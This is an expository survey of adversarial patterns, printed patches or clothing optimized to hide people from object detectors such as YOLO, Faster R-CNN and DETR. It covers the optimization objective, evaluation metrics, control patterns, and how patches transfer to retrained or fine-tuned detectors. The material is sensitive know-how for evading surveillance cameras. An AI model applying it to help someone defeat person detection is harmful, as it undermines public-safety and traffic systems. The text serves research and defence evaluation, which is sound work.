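# Transfer of person-hiding adversarial patterns between object detectors

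## How a pattern can hide a person from a detector

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a score and a label such as "person" or "car". Many surveillance and traffic cameras send their images to a detector, and later stages of the system work only from what it returns. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes roadside systems that use person detection to track pedestrians and analyse their behaviour. If the detector returns no rectangle for someone, the later stages cannot track that person. Since 2019, researchers have shown that a printed image, called an adversarial pattern, can cause this. They optimize the image by computer until a chosen detector misses the person who carries it on a piece of cardboard or wears it on a shirt. For anyone judging the risk to a real camera system, whether the pattern also works on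 other detectors is usually more important than whether it works on the one it was optimized against.

### From image to boxes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, an early detector that divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. A single neural network predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 in all. Each box has a confidence score, which combines the probability that the box contains an object with a measure of how well the box fits it. Each cell also has class probabilities, which estimate how likely an object there, if there is one, is to be a person, a dog, a bus and so on. Multiplying a box's confidence score by its cell's class probabilities gives the box a score for each class.

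Most of these boxes are useless, so they are filtered in two steps. The first step drops every box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression, finds boxes that overlap and probably cover the same object, keeps the highest-scoring one, and drops the rest.

YOLOv2, the version that the first person-hiding patch attacked, works the same way but with more candidate boxes. Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, used a 13 × 13 grid with five boxes per cell, for a total of 845 boxes at the standard image size. They also gave each box its own class scores and objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind.

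Detectors like these, which predict boxes and classes in one pass, are called one-stage detectors. Two-stage detectors split the work between two networks. In the best-known of them, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the first network gives an objectness score to each of nine reference boxes of different sizes and proportions at each position, or about 20,000 boxes for a typical photograph. Non-maximum suppression reduces these to about 2,000 proposals. The second network then classifies the contents of the highest-ranked proposals, up to 300 per image in most of the published tests. A person can therefore go undetected either because no good box reaches the second stage or because the second stage classifies the box as something other than a person.

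The third family builds on transformers, networks whose attention layers let every part of an image influence every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented the first, DETR. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, far more than the objects in a normal scene, and most of them are labeled "no object". Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction and penalizes duplicates, so the finished model needs neither reference boxes nor non-maximum suppression. The "no object" label also replaces a separate objectness score. Each prediction can draw on the whole image, including parts far from any pattern.

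The distinctions between the families have since become less clear. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks (the older, non-transformer design) still rely on non-maximum suppression, but YOLO26 itself has two output heads. One scores 8,400 candidates and needs suppression afterwards. The other, the default, returns at most 300 detections and doesn't need suppression. *TrackFlood* (2026) points out that suppression-free YOLO heads still work on a dense grid of thousands of positions, whereas RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR, has only 300 prediction slots. In YOLO26's dense head, each candidate consists of four coordinates and one score per class, so a pattern made to lower objectness in YOLOv2 has no objectness score to lower there.

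### Why hiding is harder than mislabelling

An attack on an image classifier only has to change one answer for the whole picture, but a detector produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes for the same person. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that a pattern has to lower the scores of all these boxes at once to hide the person. If it pushes only the best box below the threshold, non-maximum suppression no longer removes the second-best box as a duplicate. That box then becomes the detection, though it may fit the person slightly less well.

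Those boxes differ in position, size and shape, and some of them cover mainly the head or legs, where there is no pattern. In earlier attacks on traffic signs, stickers or prints could spread over the whole sign, whereas Wu and colleagues left the face, hands and legs uncovered. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also rates detectors as harder targets than classifiers, because the attack has to defeat many boxes of different scales and keep working as distance, angle, lighting and camera change.

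People are also awkward targets because they vary much more in appearance than an object like a stop sign, which is always an octagon and nearly always red. They differ in clothing, build, skin colour and pose, may face towards or away from the camera, and can appear against any background. A pattern that works only for one person in one photograph is of little practical use, so researchers aim for a universal pattern, a single fixed image that works on anyone in any scene.

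A detector without non-maximum suppression is not necessarily easy to fool. It lacks the step that promotes the runner-up, but it still makes many predictions, and any one that scores above the threshold for "person" is enough to detect the wearer.

### What the optimization does

Nearly all person-hiding patterns come from some version of one calculation. In the form that Wu and colleagues gave it, slightly generalized, it reads:

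$$\min_{P}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\Big[\sum_{i} \ell\big(s_i(R_\theta(I,P))\big)\Big] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the pattern and $I$ is a photograph of people. $R_\theta(I,P)$ is the same photograph after a program has pasted the pattern onto each person in it, with a random change of view $\theta$. The detector then gives candidate box $i$ the score $s_i$, and the function $\ell$ turns a high score into a penalty. The goal is to find a reasonably smooth pattern that makes the detector's scores for people as low as possible, on average over many photographs and many views of the pattern. The optimization changes only the pattern's pixels and leaves the detector fixed.

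Each part of the formula addresses one of the difficulties above. The sum over $i$ penalizes all the boxes together, including the runner-ups. Wu and colleagues chose an $\ell$ that ignores boxes already well below the detection threshold, because a pattern has a limited number of pixels and lowering those scores further would not help hide the person. Averaging over photographs makes the pattern universal, because a pattern that works only on one person's coat lowers the average very little. Averaging over $\theta$, which covers brightness, contrast, rotation and similar changes, helps the pattern work in front of a real camera.

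The last term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It discourages speckled noise, and its small weight $\gamma$ keeps it from dominating. Wu and colleagues also include it because the pasting step shrinks the pattern, so some of its pixels hardly ever affect the result and would otherwise keep arbitrary values.

Huang and colleagues, writing in 2026 about cameras mounted high above the street, still minimize an average loss over rendered images plus a weighted extra term. Their extra term also covers robustness to viewing angle and continuity from one video frame to the next.

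The scores $s_i$ come from one detector with one set of trained weights, and the optimization uses those weights to work out how each pixel should change. Some researchers add together the scores of several detectors, but otherwise the formula doesn't reward an effect on any other model, so any effect on a second detector is a by-product.

### The first printed patch against people

This line of work began at KU Leuven in Belgium, where Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres for a person to hold in front of the body. They optimized it against YOLOv2. They knew of earlier attacks on the detection of stop signs, but of none on anything as varied as people.

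Their loss differed slightly from the formula above. It used the highest score in the image instead of a sum over boxes, and it had an extra term that favoured colours a printer can reproduce. They compared patches trained to lower the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. They pasted these patches digitally onto test photographs of pedestrians and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a fixed threshold.

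| Patch on the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Optimized to lower the class score | 78% |
| Optimized to lower class score × objectness | 39% |
| Optimized to lower objectness | 26% |

The first row is 100 per cent by construction, because Thys and colleagues took the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer. The figures therefore give the share of previously detected people who are still detected, and exclude anyone YOLOv2 missed from the start. The noise row is a more important comparison, because covering part of a person with a meaningless square already lowered the share by 13 points. The best patch lowered it by about 61 points more, on the same model it was made for.

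The class score did so badly because lowering it tends to make the detector label the person as something else instead of removing the box. One patch from the experiments that included the class score came to look like a teddy bear, both to people and to the detector, and "teddy bear" is one of the classes this YOLOv2 had learned. Thys and colleagues noted that such a patch should transfer less well to a detector whose training data had no teddy bear class. Lowering objectness avoids this particular dependence on the training classes.

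They also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. In their judgement, it worked "quite well" as long as the holder kept it in the right position. They published footage and example frames but no count of successes, so the test shows that the effect can survive printing and filming, but not how often it does.

In its closing section on future work, the 2019 paper states that its patches "do not transfer well to completely different architectures like Faster R-CNN" and suggests optimizing for several architectures at the same time. It gives no figures, so it is hard to know how poorly the patches transferred. An earlier stop-sign pattern made for YOLOv2, which the paper cites, did carry over to Faster R-CNN. That pattern filled the whole red area of the sign, while the patch covered only part of the body, which may account for some of the difference. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial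 Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that carry over from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN and in the opposite direction. The 2019 remark describes one early set of patches and does not establish a general rule.

### Source, target and what the attacker knows

The source detector, which many papers call the surrogate, supplies the scores used to optimize the pattern. The target detector is the one the finished pattern is tested on. Transfer is the effect the pattern still has on a target that was not used to make it.

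In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between these two, such as one in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained weights.

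A transfer attack is white-box towards the source, since the optimization needs that model's weights, and black-box towards the target. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes this setup for a surveillance camera, where the patch is made with full access to the source and then tested on unknown person detectors. It describes its threat model as similar to those in earlier work. Terminology varies, however. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, calls transfer attacks in general "grey-box". Wu and colleagues use "black-box" for any target whose weights differ from the source's, including a retrained copy of the same architecture. NIST would probably call an attack on such a copy gray-box. A "black-box" success may therefore involve anything from a close copy of the source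 to a detector of another family, so a reader has to check which target was used.

NIST runs white-box tests because they show how a system fares against the worst-case adversary, and the 26 per cent reported by Thys and colleagues comes from a test of this kind. A person in front of a real camera seldom knows that much about the detector. He can download a public detector and optimize a pattern against it, but the camera's operator has no reason to tell him which model it runs or whether anyone has retrained it. He can't easily learn by trial either, because the detector's output goes to a control room. He therefore has to rely on the pattern transferring from the public detector to the camera's. Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks full knowledge of the target in most realistic situations.

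## How transfer is measured and why controls matter

Researchers usually report the effect of an adversarial pattern as a fall in average precision (AP) or as an attack success rate (ASR). The definitions of both vary slightly between papers, and a few choices in test setup can make the same pattern look weak or strong.

### Average precision

Both measures depend on when a predicted box counts as having found a person. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together. At the common threshold of 0.5, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive (TP). Any other box, including a duplicate, is a false positive (FP), and a person without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Precision $P$ is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of people found:

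$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

To calculate AP, researchers rank all the predicted boxes by confidence and work down the list. Recall rises as more people are found, while precision tends to fall as weaker boxes come in. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

$$AP = \sum_i (R_{i+1}-R_i)\,P_{i+1}$$

A perfect detector has an AP of 1, which many papers write as 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over all object classes, so it equals AP when people are the only class tested.

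Studies differ in how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This gives lower figures than a threshold of 0.5 alone, because many boxes that find the person don't fit tightly enough for the stricter thresholds. An AP of 0.59 in that paper therefore can't be compared directly with an AP of 0.59 from a test that used only 0.5.

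AP has the advantage of not requiring a confidence threshold, but for the same reason it can miss a successful attack. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) points out that AP depends on how the boxes rank, not on the scores themselves. If a pattern lowers the scores of all the real faces but they still rank above the false boxes, AP stays the same. A working system with a fixed threshold might then report no faces.

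### Attack success rate

ASR is easier to interpret. It is the share of people, images or video frames in which the attack succeeds at a fixed confidence threshold, but papers define success differently. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) counts an object as a success if the detector found it in the clean image but no detection covers it after the attack. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites work that counts an image as a success only if the attack removes every box in it. For photographs of printed patterns, Wu and colleagues distinguish a success (no box on the person), a partial success (a box covering less than half of the person) and a failure.

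The confidence threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, optimized a separate patch against each of eleven models and tested it digitally on that same model. These are white-box results, but a transfer test depends on the threshold in the same way. For three of the detectors they found the following success rates:

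| Detector | Lowest threshold tested | Default threshold | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% (at 0.1) | 78.3% (at 0.5) | 83.8% (at 0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% (at 0.1) | 61.9% (at 0.5) | 68.6% (at 0.7) |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% (at 0.1) | 63.6% (at 0.3) | 81.2% (at 0.4) |

GDINO-Tiny, which detects whatever object a text prompt names, seems almost immune to a patch at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and about as vulnerable as YOLO11s to the same patch at 0.4. An operator can therefore make a camera harder to fool by lowering its threshold, though this also causes more false alarms.

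*AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection for aerial search and rescue, uses one threshold for all conditions because a deployed system's threshold has to be set before a mission. Re-tuning it for each condition could make a model look robust when only the threshold had changed. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate a failure, so the benchmark reports mAP next to every headline result. In 2019, Thys and colleagues similarly chose a threshold of 0.4 from the detector's results on clean images and kept it for every patch.

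### Overlap, size and ground truth

Changing the overlap threshold affects some models far more than others. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that writes box coordinates as ordinary text, rose from 20.1 to 95.6 per cent. The rate for InternVL3-2B, which mostly returned no box under attack, rose only from 57.7 to 62.8 per cent. A stricter threshold adds failures only when the model has drawn a slightly misplaced box, because a missing box already counts as a failure at any threshold. A high attack success rate at a strict threshold may therefore mean that the model still detected the people but drew its boxes inaccurately.

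Most digital tests scale the pattern to the person, but the factor varies. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, pasted squares with sides 0.75 times the shorter side of the person's box. Bayer and colleagues used 0.5 in the main experiments of their 2026 paper, which covers less than half that area. Liang and colleagues tried four sizes between 0.25 and 1.0. Success generally rose with size, though not at every step, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

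*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) has a more extreme comparison, using patterns of coloured cells that look like splinter camouflage. When the patterns were pasted onto photographs as patches, AP was between 0.39 and 0.42, only slightly lower than the 0.45 for unoptimized patterns in the same colours. When similar patterns covered all the clothing of computer-rendered people, the most effective set of colours lowered AP from 0.70 to 0.26. The larger area probably explains much of the difference, but the two experiments also used different images and optimized the patterns differently.

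Researchers also have to decide which people the detector should have found. Some use human labels. Others, including Thys and colleagues, count the detector's own output on the clean images as 100 per cent. Suppose that human labellers marked 100 people, and that the detector finds 80 of them without a pattern and 40 with one. The detector misses 60 per cent of the labelled people under attack, but this includes 20 people it also missed without the pattern. If its clean output is the baseline instead, it misses 50 per cent. The second figure isolates the effect of the pattern better, but it doesn't show how good the detector was without the pattern, and any false alarms in the clean output are counted as people.

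### Control patterns

A control pattern, such as the random noise that Thys and colleagues used, is the same size as the adversarial pattern and shows how much of the effect comes from simply covering part of the person. Bayer and colleagues (2026) pasted on plain patches in eleven shades of grey, and YOLOv10's AP fell from 0.59 to 0.52. They then defined the effect of an adversarial patch as the AP with grey patches minus the AP with the adversarial patch.

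But grey isn't entirely neutral. In 2024 tests by Bayer and colleagues, all 28 detectors seemed particularly sensitive to mid-grey. They suspect this comes from training, where images are often padded with the same grey. If they are right, a mid-grey control overstates the effect of covering alone and makes the adversarial pattern look weaker than it is. The effect of covering also depends on the photographs. Random noise had a negligible effect on the INRIA pedestrian photographs and a much larger one on COCO, a general collection with more complex scenes. A control result from one dataset therefore can't replace a missing control on another.

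Liang and colleagues point out that subtracting the control's success rate can also understate the pattern's effect. Suppose a grey patch hides 40 people out of 100, and the adversarial patch hides the same 40 and 45 more. The raw success rate is 85 per cent, which includes people hidden merely by being covered. Subtraction gives 45 per cent, although the pattern could never have scored more than 60. Liang and colleagues instead count only the images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey patch, and measure how often the adversarial patch hides the person in those. In this example the rate is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. Their published rates, including those in the table above, are calculated this way. But the sample shrinks when the model is poor. For InternVL3-2B on street scenes, only 305 of 999 images remained.

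Tests with a real camera need controls just as much. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticizes the usual practice of counting successful video frames because such counts don't allow a fair comparison between patches. It proposes averaging the detector's highest score in each frame and comparing the result with those for a black screen and random noise.

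### The test by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues published one of the first large comparisons that included both controls and many targets. They optimized patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people and tested them on eight detectors. Four were the public models YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, R50-C4 and R50-FPN. The other four were copies of these that they had retrained from scratch. Both versions of Faster R-CNN extract image features with the same type of network, but R50-C4 searches for regions at a single resolution and R50-FPN at several. They also tested patches optimized on several detectors together.

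The results list each target detector's AP under every patch, so a reader can compare a transferred patch with the one made for that target. Clean AP ranges from 62.7 to 82.2, which shows that the ground truth was not the detectors' own output.

The controls were a plain grey patch, the single colour that did most damage to YOLOv2, a random patch, and a piece of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*. Wu and colleagues chose the painting because it resembles their YOLOv2 patch, which seems to contain people and umbrellas. It therefore tests whether any busy picture of that sort can hide a person nearly as well as the optimized patch. The painting was far less effective than the optimized patch on all eight models. It did slightly better than grey on the four YOLO models and slightly worse on the four Faster R-CNN models.

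With YOLOv3 as the target, the main figures are:

| Patch on the person | AP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6 |
| Random | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 65.6 |
| Seurat painting | 62.6 |
| Made on R50-C4 | 57.6 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 18.1 |
| Made on YOLOv3 itself | 17.8 |

The R50-C4 patch lowers AP by 24 points compared with no patch. A plain grey patch lowers it by 16, so the pattern itself accounts for only 8 of the 24 points. The YOLOv2 patch lowers AP by 47.5 points more than grey does, almost as much as the patch made for YOLOv3.

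These comparisons can be put into one number, the share of the target's own white-box effect that a transferred patch retains:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{AP_{\text{grey}} - AP_{\text{transferred}}}{AP_{\text{grey}} - AP_{\text{own}}}$$

For the YOLOv2 patch, this measure is (65.6 − 18.1) / (65.6 − 17.8), or about 99 per cent. For the R50-C4 patch, it is (65.6 − 57.6) / (65.6 − 17.8), or about 17 per cent. The measure isn't standard, and Wu and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from their published figures.

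The result for the R50-C4 patch depends on the control. The patch would appear to retain 38 per cent with the clean images as the baseline instead of grey, 24 per cent with the random patch, and 11 per cent with the painting. The YOLOv2 patch stays at about 99 per cent whichever control is used, because its effect is much larger than that of any control.

The retained share can also exceed 100 per cent. On R50-C4, the detector's own patch gives an AP of 24.5 and the YOLOv2 patch gives 21.1, against 45.9 for grey, so the retained share is 116 per cent. Optimizing a patch against a model evidently doesn't guarantee the strongest patch for it, and when a detector's own patch is weak, every transferred patch looks better by comparison. Small differences also deserve little weight, because the table gives one figure per pairing and doesn't show how much results vary between patches from the same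 source. The 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues reduced this problem by making ten patches on each of its 28 detectors.

### When a lower score does not mean a hidden person

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that both AP and ASR overstate what patches do. They propose an attack called P³A and focus on self-driving cars. In some of their images, a patch splits the detection of a pedestrian into several smaller boxes, for example one around the head and another around the legs. If none of these reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, the pedestrian counts as missed and the fragments count as false positives. In other images, a single box covers only the upper body. AP can drop to nearly zero in such cases, although a car would still have a reason to brake. Wu and colleagues had noticed something similar with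 printed clothing, where people who were still detected tended to get several fragmented boxes.

Cao and colleagues therefore propose the practical attack success rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

$$PASR = \frac{\text{images with at least one person whom no box touches}}{\text{images in which the detector found a person before the attack}}$$

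The rule counts an image as a success if the detector misses at least one person, but it counts a person as missed only if no box touches them. If a street scene has five pedestrians and the detector has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others, it misses at least one in about 41 per cent of such scenes. Cao and colleagues justify counting a single miss by citing vehicle safety rules, under which a braking system must not miss even one pedestrian. This reasoning fits security cameras less well, because there the question is usually whether the person wearing the pattern goes unseen. In a crowd, the rule can also fail to count a real success, because a neighbour's box may touch the missed person.

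PASR needs a control as much as the older measures do, since random patches scored between 16 and 23 per cent on the eight detectors in the main comparison. The figures for Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets with the detector's clean output counted as 100, show how much the choice of measure matters. The patches from P³A and from T-SEA, an earlier method for making patches that transfer, were both made on YOLOv2.

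| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.5 | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P³A | 27.0 | 52.6% | 47.5% |

The T-SEA patch lowers Faster R-CNN's mAP by 29 points more than the random patch does, but by PASR it is only 3 points better than random. The P³A patch does well on all three measures, but Cao and colleagues optimized it to reduce overlap as well as confidence, which PASR rewards. Comparing the two methods with each other is therefore less neutral than comparing each with the random patch.

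Researchers disagree about how to count misplaced boxes. Under PASR, an attack fails if the detector draws a box around the patch itself, because the patch lies on the person. Liang and colleagues count this outcome as a successful attack, and it is arguably worse than a missing box, since the system receives a confident but wrong position and size. The PASR rule is more sensible for an intruder alarm, which only needs some box labelled "person". But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box could be misled, so Liang and colleagues' objection is strongest in driving, the setting for which Cao and colleagues designed their measure.

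Their other concern is image resolution. Researchers usually optimize patches on photographs about 600 pixels across, while the driving datasets have images at least 1,200 pixels wide. Pedestrians take up a much smaller part of these images, and the patches lose much of their effect. This drop can easily be mistaken for a failure to transfer between models. With the best patch in the 2019 test by Thys and colleagues, YOLOv2 missed about 74 per cent of people. When Cao and colleagues tested a patch of this type on seven driving datasets and COCO, the same detector missed only 22 per cent, against 17 per cent with a random patch. The two tests differ in more than resolution, but both targeted YOLOv2, so a change of detector can't have caused the drop.

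### Reading a transfer table

Four checks are enough to catch most of these problems:

- Look for a control pattern of the same size on the same images. If there is only a clean baseline, the reported drop is an upper limit on what the pattern itself contributes.
- Find the pattern's success on its source detector, preferably on the same images as the transfer test. Without it, a low figure on the target could mean that the pattern was weak everywhere.
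- Check the confidence and overlap thresholds, and whether they stayed the same for the clean, control and adversarial images. A success rate at a single threshold is more convincing with an AP figure beside it.
- See how closely the targets are related to the source. The Voronoi paper describes its patterns as transferring "across detector families", but the targets are YOLO versions 9 to 12 and the source is a YOLOv10 model. In the 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues, RT-DETR was the only architecture outside the YOLO family. Shared training data also counts: in their 2026 paper, Bayer and colleagues call their own transfer test gray-box, because the patches were made with knowledge of the dataset on which the targets had been trained.

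## Retrained and fine-tuned versions of the same detector

The target most closely related to a source detector is a model with the same architecture but different weights. An attacker could easily face one, because a camera operator can download the same public YOLO model as the attacker and train it further before using it.

"Retrained" can refer to four changes. An operator can repeat the original training on the same data, so that the two models differ only by chance, mainly through their random starting weights. An operator can also train the same architecture on different data. Fine-tuning is shorter and continues training from the public weights on images from the operator's own site. In adversarial training, the detector learns from deliberately altered images so that it finds people despite an adversarial pattern. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*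 lists a change of training dataset as a separate kind of transfer, but does not list retraining on the same data.

### The same data with a new random start

Wu and colleagues presumably trained their four copies of public detectors on COCO, like the originals. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show how many points lower AP is with each patch than with a plain grey patch.

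| Patch made on the public version of | AP, public model | AP, retrained copy | Points below grey, public model | Points below grey, retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.1 |
| R50-FPN | 23.5 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 31.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 47.8 | 21.4 |

For three of the four architectures, the patch works at least as well on the copy as on the model it was made for. The two YOLOv2 models have almost the same grey scores, 48.0 and 47.1, so their results are easy to compare. Wu and colleagues also made patches on the two Faster R-CNN copies, so the retained share defined in the previous section can be calculated. It is between 93 and 98 per cent in both directions between the public model and the copy.

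The YOLOv3 patch loses about half of its effect on the retrained YOLOv3, so Wu and colleagues are too generous in concluding that "all patches transferred well to the corresponding retrained models". The retrained model is a weaker detector to begin with, with an AP of 74.5 on clean images and 57.5 with a grey patch, against 81.6 and 65.6 for the public model. Relative to the AP measured with a grey patch, the YOLOv3 patch removes 73 per cent on the public model but only 37 per cent on the retrained one. An equally strong effect would have left the retrained model with an AP of about 16, not 36. The patch does still transfer, since it lowers the retrained model's AP by 21 points more than a grey patch does.

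The YOLOv2 patch lowers the retrained YOLOv3's AP to 25.7, while the YOLOv3 patch lowers it only to 36.1, so the retrained model isn't hard to fool in general. The YOLOv3 patch is also more effective on the retrained YOLOv2 (31 points below grey) than on the retrained YOLOv3. This may be because the YOLOv3 copy differs from the public model in more than its random start. It scored seven points below the public version on clean images, while the other three copies came within a point of theirs. But Wu and colleagues trained only one copy of each architecture, so the result could also be chance. Either way, an operator can't rely on training a new copy of a detector for protection.

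### Different training data

Wu and colleagues also tested their COCO patches on the INRIA pedestrian photographs and on Pascal VOC, an older collection with 20 object classes. They used R50-C4 and R50-FPN in three combinations. In two of these, the detectors had been trained on COCO and only the test photographs were new, so the results show that the patches work in unfamiliar scenes, but not that they work on a detector trained on different data.

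The third combination used detectors trained on VOC and tested them on INRIA photographs. The patches still worked, and those made on several detectors at once lowered AP by "large margins". The VOC-trained detectors were less robust on the INRIA photographs than the COCO-trained ones. Wu and colleagues present these results as charts and don't test whether the amount of shared training data makes a difference.

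Earlier evidence on that point comes from a different kind of attack, which adds faint noise to the whole image. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) compared two Faster R-CNN models with the same architecture, one trained on VOC 2007 and the other on VOC 2007 and 2012 combined. Noise made on the second model lowered the first model's mAP from 58.7 to 13.1, and noise made on the first left the second with an mAP of 22.2. The attack transferred strongly in both directions, but the models shared many training images because one training set contained the other.

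In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models based on Darknet, the network behind the early YOLO versions, on datasets designed to share different numbers of images. They then attacked the models with Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), another method that adds noise to the whole image. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) summarize the result as a correlation, with attacks transferring better between models that shared more training data.

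Manasut and colleagues ran a larger test on ship detection. They took six YOLO models with public COCO weights and trained each on seven combinations of three ship datasets, which gave 42 detectors. They used each detector as the source for an attack on all 42, including itself, for 1,764 pairings. The attack was a form of TOG that makes a detector report ships that aren't there.

The results partly fit the earlier finding. Attacks from models trained only on ABOships-PLUS, a dataset of mostly small vessels, lowered mAP by 13.5 per cent on average, but by only 2.2 per cent against targets that shared no training data with the source model. For source models trained on another dataset, SeaShips, excluding targets with shared training data slightly raised the average reduction, from 5.7 to 6.4 per cent.

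This is likely because detectors trained on ABOships-PLUS are easier to disrupt, since its ships are small and blend into the background. Leaving out the overlapping pairs removes these detectors from the average when ABOships-PLUS is the source and gives them more weight when SeaShips is the source. The averages therefore reflect both the effect of overlap and differences between the datasets.

All the evidence on overlap comes from noise spread over the whole image, which a person couldn't wear. If the finding also holds for patches, a detector trained only on an operator's private images should be harder to attack than one trained on COCO. Wu and colleagues' VOC result suggests the advantage may be small, at least when the private dataset is less varied than COCO.

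The photographs used to make a patch can also affect how well it transfers. Wu and colleagues' tests with printed posters included a YOLOv2 patch optimized on INRIA photographs instead of COCO ones. It had a high success rate on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors.

### Fine-tuning on a site's own images

Fine-tuning is probably the change that matters most to operators, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Manasut and colleagues both made and tested their attacks on fine-tuned ship detectors, so their results don't show how well an attack made on a public model works after that model is fine-tuned.

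For the master's thesis *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (Politecnico di Torino, 2025), Quaranta fine-tuned YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 to detect drones, once on real photographs and once with computer-generated images added. He then pasted ten published patches onto the drones in 100 test images. Five came from a paper on camouflage against aerial surveillance, four from the 2019 paper by Thys and colleagues, and one from an early paper on fooling image classifiers.

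The three most effective patches all came from the aerial camouflage paper, and none of the four patches made to hide people was among them. All three contained eye-like shapes, so Quaranta drew a patch by hand with three eye-like circles and tested it too. The table shows AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Fine-tuned detector | Clean AP | Change with the best published patch | Change with the hand-drawn patch |
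|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, real images | 96.0 | −7.5 | −4.3 |
| YOLOv5, synthetic images added | 95.9 | −23.0 | −19.2 |
| YOLOv8, real images | 90.7 | −9.5 | −8.5 |
| YOLOv8, synthetic images added | 93.3 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| YOLOv10, real images | 90.5 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| YOLOv10, synthetic images added | 93.4 | −9.8 | −6.8 |

Most of the effects are small. The best published patch lowers AP by about 9 points on average, and the hand-drawn one, which involved no optimization, lowers it by about 7. Quaranta modelled the drawing on the successful patches, so it isn't a neutral control. Still, if it works nearly as well as they do, very little of their effect can depend on the exact pixels optimization produced.

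Adding synthetic images to the fine-tuning data made YOLOv5 and YOLOv10 more vulnerable to the best published patch but YOLOv8 less vulnerable. Some of this variation may be noise, since there were only 100 test images.

These figures don't show that fine-tuning stops person-hiding patterns. Quaranta tested the patches on drones, though most were made to hide something else, and he copied them as images from the published papers and enlarged them. The public COCO models have no drone class, so he couldn't test the same patches on the same task before fine-tuning. He suggests two explanations, that the patches don't carry over to a new kind of object or that the fine-tuned models are more robust, but his test can't distinguish between them.

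A useful test would take a pattern made on a public person detector and measure its effect on that detector before and after fine-tuning on a site's own images, with a grey control both times. Neither Quaranta nor Manasut and colleagues did this. For now, the best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who retrained four models from scratch and found three of them as vulnerable as the originals. Fine-tuning starts from the public weights, so it will usually change a model less than training from scratch. This evidence is indirect, but it's a good reason not to treat fine-tuning as a defence until someone has tested it.

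### Training against adversarial patterns

Adversarial training optimizes the detector's weights as well as the alterations to the image:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_{w}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ lists the correct boxes and labels, and $f_w$ is the detector with weights $w$. The inner step searches for the alteration $\delta$, within set limits, that most increases the detector's error $L$. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the detector finds the objects despite the alteration.

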